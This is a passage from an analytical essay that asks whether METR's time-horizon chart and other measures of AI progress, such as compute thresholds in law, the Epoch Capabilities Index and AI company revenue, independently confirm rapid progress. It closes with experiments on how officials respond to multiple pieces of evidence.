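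A forecast from the original chart would have been far too high. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used roughly 1.7 × 10²³ operations. With a doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run would have reached 10²⁶ by May 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that month, used about 3 × 10²³, some 300 times less. Part of the error comes from starting with AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than most models of its time. Nobody had to retract anything, however, because the chart described 2012 to 2018 fairly well and training compute kept growing exponentially, though more slowly.

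### Did the chart lead to compute thresholds in law?

Several governments later set legal thresholds based on training compute. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs extra safeguards, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires safety disclosures from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

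OpenAI's chart probably helped to make compute a familiar measure of AI progress, but neither Biden's order nor the AI Act mentions it, and their compute thresholds do not come from it. The chart's vertical axis is marked up to 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10²³ operations, and even the European threshold is more than ten times higher. The laws also set a level of compute, while the chart's main finding was a rate of growth, so lawmakers would not have needed a different threshold if Amodei and Hernandez had found a doubling time of 5.7 months instead of 3.4.

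Lawmakers had practical reasons, independent of any trend, to choose compute. A company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and few companies can afford the largest runs, so a high threshold spares small developers. In 2023, 10²⁶ operations was more than any known model had used. The chart may have directly influenced the rules, but this is a plausible guess without drafting papers or statements from the people who wrote them.

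The thresholds do depend on a different claim, that models trained with more compute are more capable and therefore more dangerous. Hernandez himself helped to show that this link weakens over time, which means a fixed threshold lets through more capable models every year. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. If language models had improved at only that pace since Biden's order, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have needed about 2 × 10²⁵ by December 2026.

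Figures from Anthropic suggest that compute alone does not explain how capable its recent models are. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these were among the most capable in the world when they came out. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind these models, and that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent progress. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic is describing its own models, and it has an interest in where regulators draw the line.

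The consequences differ between laws. In California, a company that has trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations keeps its general duties, but it need not publish the report required for each new frontier model if a new model falls below that threshold. Such a model can still exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵. The AI Act's drafters evidently expected their threshold to become outdated, since the Act allows the European Commission to change it as algorithms improve, and to designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users.

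### Why some of the claims survived

The hockey stick's main claim survived because people could test it with evidence that did not share its faults. Borehole and glacier records matched it for the last 400 years, and larger sets of proxies later supported it for longer periods. Reinhart and Rogoff's threshold had no such support. The sharp drop in growth depended on how they averaged one dataset, and it disappeared when Herndon and colleagues averaged the data differently. OpenAI's trend held up in a weaker form because anyone who could estimate the compute of new models could extend it and correct the rate.

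The policy arguments also differed in how much they depended on their charts. Physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so the argument for cutting emissions did not depend on Mann's graph. Nobody had a comparable explanation of why growth should collapse when debt reaches 90% of GDP, so an argument for that particular limit had little support once the average changed. Compute thresholds have some basis because more training compute usually makes a model more capable, but the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. METR's chart most resembles the compute threshold, because its trend is well supported but its link to harm is not settled.

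None of the policies clearly changed because its chart did not hold up. They may have had better support elsewhere, as climate policy did, or the politicians may have already made up their minds. So the fact that a policy survived does not show that it was sound.

Three cases cannot show how often arguments built on one chart fail. All three are famous, two of them largely because critics found mistakes, and a chart whose errors nobody noticed would not be on this list. The cases also don't show that more indicators would have prevented the problems. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking combined dozens of indicators and was still discontinued after a scandal over its data.

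## Do other measures of AI progress confirm the chart independently?

Researchers can check METR's chart against other measures, as they did with the hockey stick. Epoch AI's index, time horizons computed by other researchers and the income of AI companies have all risen quickly over the same years. The more of the chart's possible faults these measures share, the less they confirm it.

### How much agreement is worth

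Suppose that n measures estimate the same quantity with errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one measure's error gives no clue to another's. If ρ is 1, all the errors rise and fall together. When the error of a single measure has the variance v, the error of their average has the variance

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent errors this would be just v / n. Correlated measures are therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

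effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten measures whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as 1.2 independent measures, while ten with a correlation of 0.2 count as 3.6. Adding more measures with the same correlation soon adds little, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. That limit is 1.25 when ρ is 0.8, so even a thousand such measures count for less than two measures with a correlation of 0.2, which count as 1.7.

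Even a rough measure can be valuable if its errors are independent of those in the other measures. If nine measures have errors with a correlation of 0.8, adding a tenth of the same kind raises their effective number by 0.003. Adding an independent measure with four times the error variance raises it by 0.25, about 80 times as much, provided that it estimates the same quantity.

Nobody knows ρ for measures of AI progress, and people usually quote a different correlation, the one between the measures' scores. Two thermometers in the same garden give highly correlated readings because the temperature changes, but both may still read two degrees too high. Across AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) correlates well with the logarithm of METR's time horizons, but real progress and shared errors would each produce that correlation.

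### When agreement misleads

The philosopher William Wimsatt called a result robust when several independent methods lead to it, but in 1981 he warned that methods that seem independent may not be. In one of his examples, a series of mathematical models in biology all led to the conclusion that natural selection between groups hardly matters. Michael Wade found that the models shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection, so comparing their results could not test those assumptions. One was that migrants from all the groups mix in a single pool before founding new groups, which removes most of the differences between groups.

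In 2018 Jonah Schupbach proposed a more practical way to judge a new method, by whether it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results. Brownian motion is an example. In 1827 Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggling in water, and one explanation was that they were alive. He then saw ground-up rock do the same, which ruled that explanation out. Brown used the same microscope lens throughout, so the observations were not independent in every respect, but Schupbach's test does not require that.

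Several other explanations could account for the trend in METR's chart. The contractors' times may be distorted, or the models may have seen the tasks before. The mix of tasks may affect the shape of the trend. AI companies may also be training their models on the kind of problem that a program can score, so that test results improve faster than useful ability. A measure that rules out distorted times may not rule out this effect of training.

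Two matching results from one instrument can sometimes support a hypothesis better than one result from each of two instruments, as Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003. In their model, an unreliable instrument produces random results, so matching results are a sign that the instrument works. The regularity of METR's line counts in its favour for the same reason. But a biased instrument also produces consistent results, and most complaints about the chart are about bias.

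Jacob Stegenga has pointed to a more basic difficulty: different methods often disagree, and the idea of robustness gives no rule for weighing them when they do. With AI, it is tempting to collect only the curves that rise steeply.

### Time horizons in other fields

The table compares METR's chart with measures that people cite in its support. Project Euler is a website of mathematical programming puzzles.

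| Measure | Who chose the tasks? | Can a program score them? | Does it use human working time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's chart | METR | yes | yes, mostly measured |
| METR's study of other fields | makers of existing benchmarks | mostly | yes, often estimated |
| Horizons on Project Euler | the website | yes | yes, from its fastest solvers |
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber trend | the institute | yes | yes |
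| ECI | many benchmark makers | mostly | no |
| AI companies' revenue | customers | no | no |
| Open problems in mathematics | mathematicians | only if the proof is in a computer-checkable form | no |

In July 2025 Thomas Kwa and a colleague at METR applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. On software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours or more, doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled much more slowly, about once every 20 months.

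A reader commenting on Witkin's article in Transformer cited this study as evidence that the trend extends beyond METR's own tasks. Witkin replied that the other benchmarks have many of the same faults. He said that annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are no more realistic, and AI companies tune their models for all of these tests. He concluded that there were "too many correlated sources of error" for the other benchmarks to support METR's.

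Witkin's point about the human times is weaker than it looks because guesses, though usually less accurate than measurements, go wrong for different reasons. METR's contractors were slow partly because they did not know the software, which does not affect an annotator's guess about a mathematics problem. For both kinds of error to create a false trend, both would have to grow with task length in much the same way. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that errors in the contractors' times produced METR's trend.

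His argument about training is stronger. Horizons grew fastest in fields with checkable answers, which companies train for. If this training raises test scores more than useful ability, it will do so in both coding and mathematics, so using nine benchmarks will be little better than using one for detecting the problem. Tesla's slower progress is consistent with that suspicion, but it is only one example, and cars differ from chatbots in too many ways for it to settle the question.

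The time horizon is not a meaningful measure in some fields. METR found that the time a person needs for a question about a video is a poor predictor of whether a model will answer it correctly. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak link across a broad range of economically useful tasks. A researcher can still calculate a 50% horizon in such cases, but it means little if models fail short tasks almost as often as long ones. This does not undermine the trend in software, but a similar chart may not exist for office work in general.

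### Horizons that METR did not compute

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used human times with nearly the opposite bias to METR's. Each Project Euler problem has a single number as its answer, and the site records how long after publication each user solves it. Holmes and Schmitt took 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026, measured each problem's length by the geometric mean of its five fastest human times, and fitted METR's logistic curve to thousands of AI attempts. The strongest models had 50% horizons of about 2.5 to 4.3 hours, and the best horizon doubled about every 75 days.

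METR's comparable figure, for models released since 2024, is 89 days. METR's contractors were new to the work, while Holmes and Schmitt used the five fastest solvers on a puzzle site, who are among the quickest people in the world at such problems. The two groups yield similar growth rates, which is good evidence against the first rival explanation, distorted human times. Because the problems are recent, models are also less likely to have memorised the answers. But Holmes and Schmitt tested models from many of the same companies as METR, fitted the same kind of curve, and used problems that a program can mark. Their doubling time is also based on about a year of results.

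Holmes and Schmitt also tested the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that a machine's search for a proof lengthens faster than a person's as problems get harder. They measured machine effort by the amount of text a model generates for each correct answer. For 20 of 25 models, that amount grew more slowly than the time people needed. When the human time doubled, GPT-5.4 at its highest setting needed about 56% more text. This removes one reason to expect horizons to stall on longer problems, though the calculation includes only problems that a model solved at least half the time.

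The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete unaided in its own tests was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute builds its own tasks and does not sell AI, but it also wrote Inspect, the testing software that METR adopted for its larger task suite, so a fault in Inspect could affect both organisations' results.

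The institute confirms that time horizons grow exponentially in a neighbouring field, but only about half as fast as in METR's recent data. The institute's doubling time is eight months, while METR's for models released since 2023 is 131 days, a little over four months. METR's long-run figure of about seven months is closer, but the comparison is misleading because the institute's trend covers only recent years. An advocate who cites both sources should give both rates.

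### The Epoch Capabilities Index

At first sight, the ECI is a much broader check. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* places models on a single scale by combining many benchmarks, around 50 in all, with results for some 200 models. It does so with the formula

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped logistic function that METR uses. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α_b is 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty should score 27%, a model exactly at its difficulty 50%, and a model two units above it 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores.

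This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If model A beats model B on one benchmark and model B beats model C on another, the formula places all three on one scale. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius. For example, GPT-5 scored 2.7 on Epoch's first scale and scores about 150 on the current one.

METR's formula turns out to be almost the same. Written in terms of a model's 50% horizon, h, it gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

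P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Substituting capability for log₂ h and difficulty for log₂ t turns this into Epoch's formula, so capability on Epoch's scale corresponds to the logarithm of METR's horizon. If the ECI rises by the same number of points each year, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. A straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential curve on METR's can therefore describe the same progress.

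### Are the two charts one picture?

Gregory Lewis, who wrote a critique of AI measurement in 2026 as a contractor for the research group Forethought, argues that METR's chart of time horizons is essentially a chart of test scores with a transformed vertical axis, because METR's calculation adds surprisingly little to a simple count of the tasks each model passes. He found that each rise of six percentage points in the share of tasks passed corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. One could therefore draw METR's results as fairly steady growth in test scores or as exponential growth in hours, and the data do not favour either as the true shape of AI progress.

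He thinks the exponential may come from people rather than from AI, because the time a person needs tends to multiply as a problem gets harder. A doctoral student in mathematics may solve in an hour a problem that would take a teenager weeks of study, yet few would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If equal steps in difficulty multiply the time people need, steady progress by AI will look exponential on a chart that measures it in human hours.

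Taking the hours literally also leads to odd results. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice as long as the one for Opus 4.5, so on that scale a single update added more than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis accepts that hours are slightly easier to defend as a measure of what AI can do for an employer, who pays by the hour, but models' horizons have so far been only loosely linked to their economic value.

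Both the ECI and the time horizon began to rise faster in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Lewis suspects that changes in the tests caused both shifts, in which case they would not be two confirmations of one acceleration. The shift in METR's data comes when models pass about a quarter of the tasks. At that point they run out of one-step SWAA tasks and start to be measured mainly by the longer HCAST tasks. A long task resembles a chain of short ones. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a chain of 20 steps 36% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the chain 54% of the time. Steady progress on single steps would therefore seem to speed up when the longer tasks became the main measure.

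The ECI went through a similar change. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the new models. They also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Epoch's formula should correct for sharper tests, but only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-curve, and they do so only roughly. Progress on WeirdML, a single benchmark Epoch used as a cross-check, did not speed up in 2024. Lewis himself considers this evidence far from conclusive.

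Two replies weaken this objection. First, a shared formula does not force the two charts to agree, because METR's horizons use human working times and the ECI does not. Tasks that take people twice as long might not have been harder for AI by any consistent amount, and for questions about videos they were not. So when horizons and the ECI rise together over many years, that is some evidence that human time is a sensible scale for difficulty in software, as Lewis grants.

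The other reply divides the data by company. Writing in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that the ECI's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. The slope for OpenAI's models roughly doubled that year, while the slope for Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Epoch scores both companies' models on the same scale, so a change in the benchmarks alone should have changed both slopes at about the same time.

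This is strong evidence against a purely mechanical artefact. It is weaker evidence against Lewis's suggestion that the new tests favoured reasoning models, since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Even so, Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before its own trend line changed slope. The results for any one company are sparse and noisy, so the question is still open. The growth since 2019 does not depend on the answer, but the ECI and METR's chart should not count as two separate confirmations that AI progress sped up in 2024.

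### Revenue and unsolved problems

Revenue can test the worry about training in a way that another benchmark cannot, because customers don't choose a product based on whether a program can mark its answers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold. Paying customers evidently found the models increasingly useful.

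Most of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, not from either main company growing faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If Anthropic has a tenth of their combined revenue and OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold. At the same company growth rates, the total grows 6.8-fold once Anthropic has half. The industry's trend line can therefore bend because a different company comes to dominate it, as with the ECI in 2024.

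Revenue responds to prices, sales staff and new products built on old models, as well as to capability. It therefore measures capability with large errors, but METR's contractors and mix of tasks cannot have caused them. Revenue supports the claim that models are becoming more useful, but it doesn't give a doubling time for the length of tasks they can complete. User numbers are weaker evidence, because a free chatbot can attract users without becoming more capable.

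Lewis regards economic measures as the least bad summary of AI progress because people already know why they matter. A minister can see without training that a doubling of unemployment would be serious, whereas an ECI of 300 means nothing to most people. But effects on employment are still hard to detect, and a government that waits for them gives up the early warning that made METR's chart attractive.

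Unsolved mathematics problems are a good test of whether AI can do more than memorise, because no training data can contain a solution that nobody has found. Mathematicians also chose most of the famous problems long before language models existed, so no one picked them to suit AI. AI systems solved a number of them in 2026, which rules out the theory that models only repeat what they have read. Models might still excel mainly where answers can be checked, as proofs can. Solved problems also don't give a rate of progress unless someone records all the failed attempts.

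Measures closer to ordinary work fit the chart less well, as Naam found when he compared the chart with internal tasks at OpenAI and Google. So the evidence most independent of METR's chart supports the direction of the trend but gives little support to any particular number of hours or months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR itself tried to use more than one measure in its November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems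 or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes scores for unreleased models. AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

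Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lewis's objection also applies to AECI, which is built like the ECI. "Twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, and several of Anthropic's benchmarks are nearing saturation.

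Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data quite well. On that reading, Anthropic sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure for much of 2026.

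METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic gained in late 2025 what OpenAI had gained a year earlier from large-scale training of models to reason. OpenAI's trend line steepened by a similar amount in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, so the dispute is mainly about why the faster pace has lasted.

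Outsiders cannot settle whether AI deserves the credit, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld details that could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and has not seen the full version. In the public version, one Anthropic researcher favours an explanation other than AI, but that explanation is redacted.

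These gaps matter more than they would in a study with one measure, because the value of combining evidence depends on how independent the errors in each source are. Readers can't judge that without seeing the evidence. METR's staff may have seen several lines of evidence with different weaknesses, or several views of the same benchmark scores. METR adds that much of the hidden material had more than one plausible interpretation. The public has only one index and the judgement of an organisation with a good record to go on.

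METR's other result that month is also only a partial confirmation, because it indicates fast progress but at a slower rate. Since ECI points correspond to doublings of the horizon, progress at 1.4 times the earlier pace should shorten METR's doubling time for models released since 2024 from 89 days to about 64. The new time-horizon chart by Kinniment and colleagues has a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The new tasks may be harder in ways that their length does not capture, or the 3.6 months may average over a longer period.

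The exact rate matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the reason for the increase. An estimate of 1.9 is just below that threshold, but its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends above it. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July to be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment, which would let someone outside the two organisations check how many separate lines of evidence it contains.

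## Do several indicators persuade officials better than one?

Several independent measures of AI progress deserve more trust than one, but officials may not find them more persuasive. Experiments with officials offer only weak support for the idea that adding evidence makes a case more persuasive. In the experiment closest to this question, pooled results from five studies influenced policy staff more than a single study did, but the difference was statistically significant on only one of six outcomes. In another, extra evidence mainly helped politicians who already liked the conclusion. None of these experiments used measures of AI progress, so applying their results to METR's chart takes some guesswork.

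### Five studies against one

In *Learning about Cumulative Learning*, Nellis, Dunning and colleagues used a one-day event in Washington to compare the effect of presenting several studies with that of presenting one. The 55 participants worked mostly on governance and democracy programmes. Just over half worked for non-profits and about a fifth for the government. The event was about whether voters punish bad politicians when given information about them before an election. Six coordinated field experiments in five countries had found that such information had little or no effect.

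Each participant had to predict the result of one of the six experiments without seeing it. Participants then heard four presentations in random order and could revise their predictions after each. One covered a single experiment, and another covered a meta-analysis of the five experiments the participant was not predicting. The other two were a talk on an outside study from Brazil, in which published audits had clearly reduced the vote for corrupt mayors, and a placebo talk without any results.

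Compared with the placebo, the meta-analysis significantly changed participants' answers on four of the six measures, while a single experiment did so on none. In a direct comparison between the two, all six differences favoured the meta-analysis, but only one was significant, the share of an imaginary $1 million that participants would spend on informing voters.

The experiment was too small to rule out a larger advantage from seeing several studies. Each comparison used fewer than 50 people. With 24 people in each group and about half of them predicting correctly, the gap between groups must reach roughly 28 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

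On predictions about votes, the Brazilian study pulled participants away from the right answer by more than the meta-analysis pulled them towards it. Nellis and colleagues see no sign that participants were especially swayed by large effects, and the meta-analysis did have more influence on spending. Still, an advocate with five dull indicators should expect an opponent's one striking example to weaken their case.

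The conditions were also unusually favourable to pooled evidence. The five experiments shared a design and supported the same conclusion, and the presenters had already combined the results. Measures of AI progress use different units, such as hours, index points and dollars, and grow at different rates, so officials who see several of them have to combine them themselves.

### When more evidence widens disagreement

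In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues tested whether more evidence overcomes politicians' prior attitudes. They surveyed 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of the national total. Councillors decide whether to hire private companies for public services, a question that divides left and right.

An initial experiment showed that political labels strongly affected how the councillors read data. Some compared parents' satisfaction with a public and a private school, while others saw the same numbers for "school A" and "school B". Without the labels, about three quarters picked the better school. In this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, labels raised the share of correct answers to 84–98% among councillors whose attitudes most favoured the better provider. Among those most opposed to it, only 38–61% answered correctly.

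In a further experiment, the councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries. They saw results for one, three or five types of injury. The same provider did better for every type, with a success rate of about 83% against 75% for the other. Baekgaard and colleagues expected councillors to be more likely to identify the better provider when they saw results for more types of injury.

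When the private provider was better, correct answers among its strongest supporters rose from 77% with one line to 92% with five. The gap between them and its strongest opponents grew from 28 to 50 percentage points, which implies that correct answers among opponents fell from 49 to 42%. In a council split evenly between the two camps, the average would rise only from 63 to 67%, while the disagreement would nearly double.

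This is weaker evidence of a backlash than it may seem, because the drop among opponents was not statistically significant. The gap widened by a similar amount when the public provider was better, but that change was not significant either. Among 1,006 Danish citizens, the number of rows made no clear difference. The experiment measured whether people read a table correctly, not whether they changed their minds about a policy. Still, it suggests that repeating the same point in more rows will not win over hostile politicians.

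Opinion on AI may be less rigid, since the White House and Bernie Sanders both accepted METR's trend but drew opposite conclusions from it. The Danish result would matter more if belief in rapid AI progress became a party position.

### Why a second study should move people less

Even a perfectly rational official would respond less to each additional study. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, use the standard rule for combining a belief with a new result:

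new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate), where k = V / (V + S)

Each study moves the official's estimate a fraction k = V/(V + S) of the way towards the study's result, where V is the variance of the official's current belief and S is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a programme to have no effect, three independent studies each report a gain of 12 points, and each study is as uncertain as the official was at the start. Then k is 1/2 for the first study, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third, so the estimate rises to 6, then 8, then 9. Each later study changes the estimate less but still makes it more certain.

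A small response to a second AI indicator therefore does not prove that officials ignore convergent evidence. It is harder to tell whether they become more certain by the right amount. Vivalt and Coville tested 400 people, mostly at development-bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants gave their expectations for programmes that raise school enrolment, saw two imaginary study results and revised their answers.

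Participants changed their views more when results were better than they expected than when results were worse. They also seemed to pay too little attention to confidence intervals, though this effect was significant in only one of three analyses. Vivalt and Coville simulated how these biases would affect participants after six studies. The typical participant's 95% range would be 2.2 points wide, although the evidence justified a range of 3.2 points. Several AI charts could make officials overconfident in the same way, especially if the charts share errors.

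Participants seemed more careful when real money was at stake. In another part of the experiment, they divided real funds between programmes and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. They gave cash transfer programmes 8.4 percentage points less of the money when the results for those programmes had wide confidence intervals. So officials can take uncertainty into account, and in a follow-up they did this better when Vivalt and Coville gave them sample sizes instead of confidence intervals.

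### Officials respond more to size than to confirmation

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports an experiment that measured the separate effect of confirming evidence on officials' choices. In November 2025, 1,713 American local government staff, only 2.5% of them elected, compared pairs of imaginary programmes and chose which, if either, to recommend. A table described each programme by up to 15 features, such as its cost and the size of its effect, which the researchers varied at random.

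| Difference between programmes | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 percentage points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable political context | +8.9 |
| Lower instead of higher cost | +5.7 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants in the evaluation instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | +2.2 (not significant) |

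A successful replication, in which researchers repeat a study and get the same result, made no meaningful difference unless the second effect was larger than the first. Spohn and colleagues found that participants thought programmes with large effects also had better evidence behind them, even when the evidence was the same. This probably explains the result, because a replication adds little for someone who already trusts a large effect.

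This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade officials by adding a second AI indicator, because an indicator that agrees with METR's chart is much like a successful replication. The comparison is imperfect, since the replication was one line in a crowded table about a housing, criminal justice or staff wellbeing programme. Still, the number of features does not seem to have overwhelmed participants, as tables with fewer than 10 features and tables with more than 20 produced similar choices in pilot tests. Another limitation is that only 0.7% of the people invited took part.

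*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians rated imprecise and correlational evidence as less informative than better evidence, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the effects were large, good and bad evidence persuaded them equally.

Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a more hopeful result from an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States. The officials read about policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Evidence from several large studies raised their support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while anecdotes and single small studies barely changed it. But the stronger evidence was both higher in quality and greater in quantity, so the experiment can't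 separate the two effects. Spohn and colleagues varied quality and quantity separately, so their study is the better guide to what confirmation adds.

If officials respond most to size, the choice of headline figure matters more than the number of charts behind it. In the same experiment, staff were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when the effects were shown as percentage changes rather than as percentage points or standardised units. An advocate choosing among the growth rates in METR's data can expect the fastest rate to impress officials most, although it is the least certain.

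### From belief to action

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazilian mayors. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil. In the first, 764 municipal officials could learn the result of one study on early childhood programmes. They changed their beliefs more when the study was large, although about a quarter did not change them at all. The officials showed little sign of the confirmation bias found in Denmark, but the estimates were imprecise and the topic was less partisan than the Danish one.

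In the second experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited a random half of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 38% came. The speaker presented findings from several studies. Fifteen to 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. Averaged over all the invited mayors, whether or not they attended, the increase was about four points.

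No group of mayors heard about only one study, so we cannot attribute the gain to the number of studies. The letters were cheap and easy to introduce. A restriction on AI development would cost far more and face organised opposition, and officials considering one could not look up the result of a trial in another town.

Who delivers the evidence can matter as much as what it contains. *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues) describes a nationwide trial in which local policymakers received information about a cheap, non-ideological policy. Adoption was 65% higher when the sending institution shared the policymaker's ideology. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and Kc) found that policymakers would accept a programme with a 5-point smaller effect on enrolment if a local expert recommended it.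 *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima, 2021) found that American education officials prefer studies from places like their own. An additional AI indicator may therefore help most when it comes from an organisation the official already trusts, which is a separate consideration from whether it is statistically independent.

More evidence also gives readers more to choose from. *The Politics of Evidence Selection* describes an experiment in which Austrian political candidates could choose between a finding that cutting migrants' benefits reduces migration and a finding that it increases poverty among immigrants. Candidates from the far-right Freedom Party disproportionately chose the finding that suited their party, while centrists chose more evenly. Similarly, if a set of AI indicators includes doubling times of both four months and eight, someone who wants delay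 can quote the slower figure and ignore the rest, although even that figure shows rapid growth.

Few experiments have tested how legislators respond to information about AI. In a 2023 study, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Stories attracted about as much interest as expert information. The experiment measured whether legislators engaged with the material, not what they came to believe, and it did not compare one indicator with several.

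### Help with judging a number

Officials may need help interpreting evidence more than they need additional evidence. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked 191 US federal officials the most they would pay to fund various imaginary programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, what they achieved and how long the effects lasted. Multiplying these three factors gave each programme's total impact, and some versions had 10, 100 or 1,000 times the impact of others.

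The prices officials put on programmes rose far more slowly than the programmes' impact. Toma and Bell measured an elasticity of 0.33, so a programme with ten times the impact was worth only about 2.1 times as much to the officials (10^0.33 ≈ 2.1).

Two simple aids made officials' valuations more sensitive to impact. Showing two versions of a programme side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, so that officials valued ten times the impact about 3.9 times as much. Showing a calculated annual cost per person raised the elasticity by 0.20, giving a multiple of about 3.4, even though officials could have worked out that cost from the figures they already had. In a separate experiment with 500 members of the public, the two aids together had about twice the effect of either alone.

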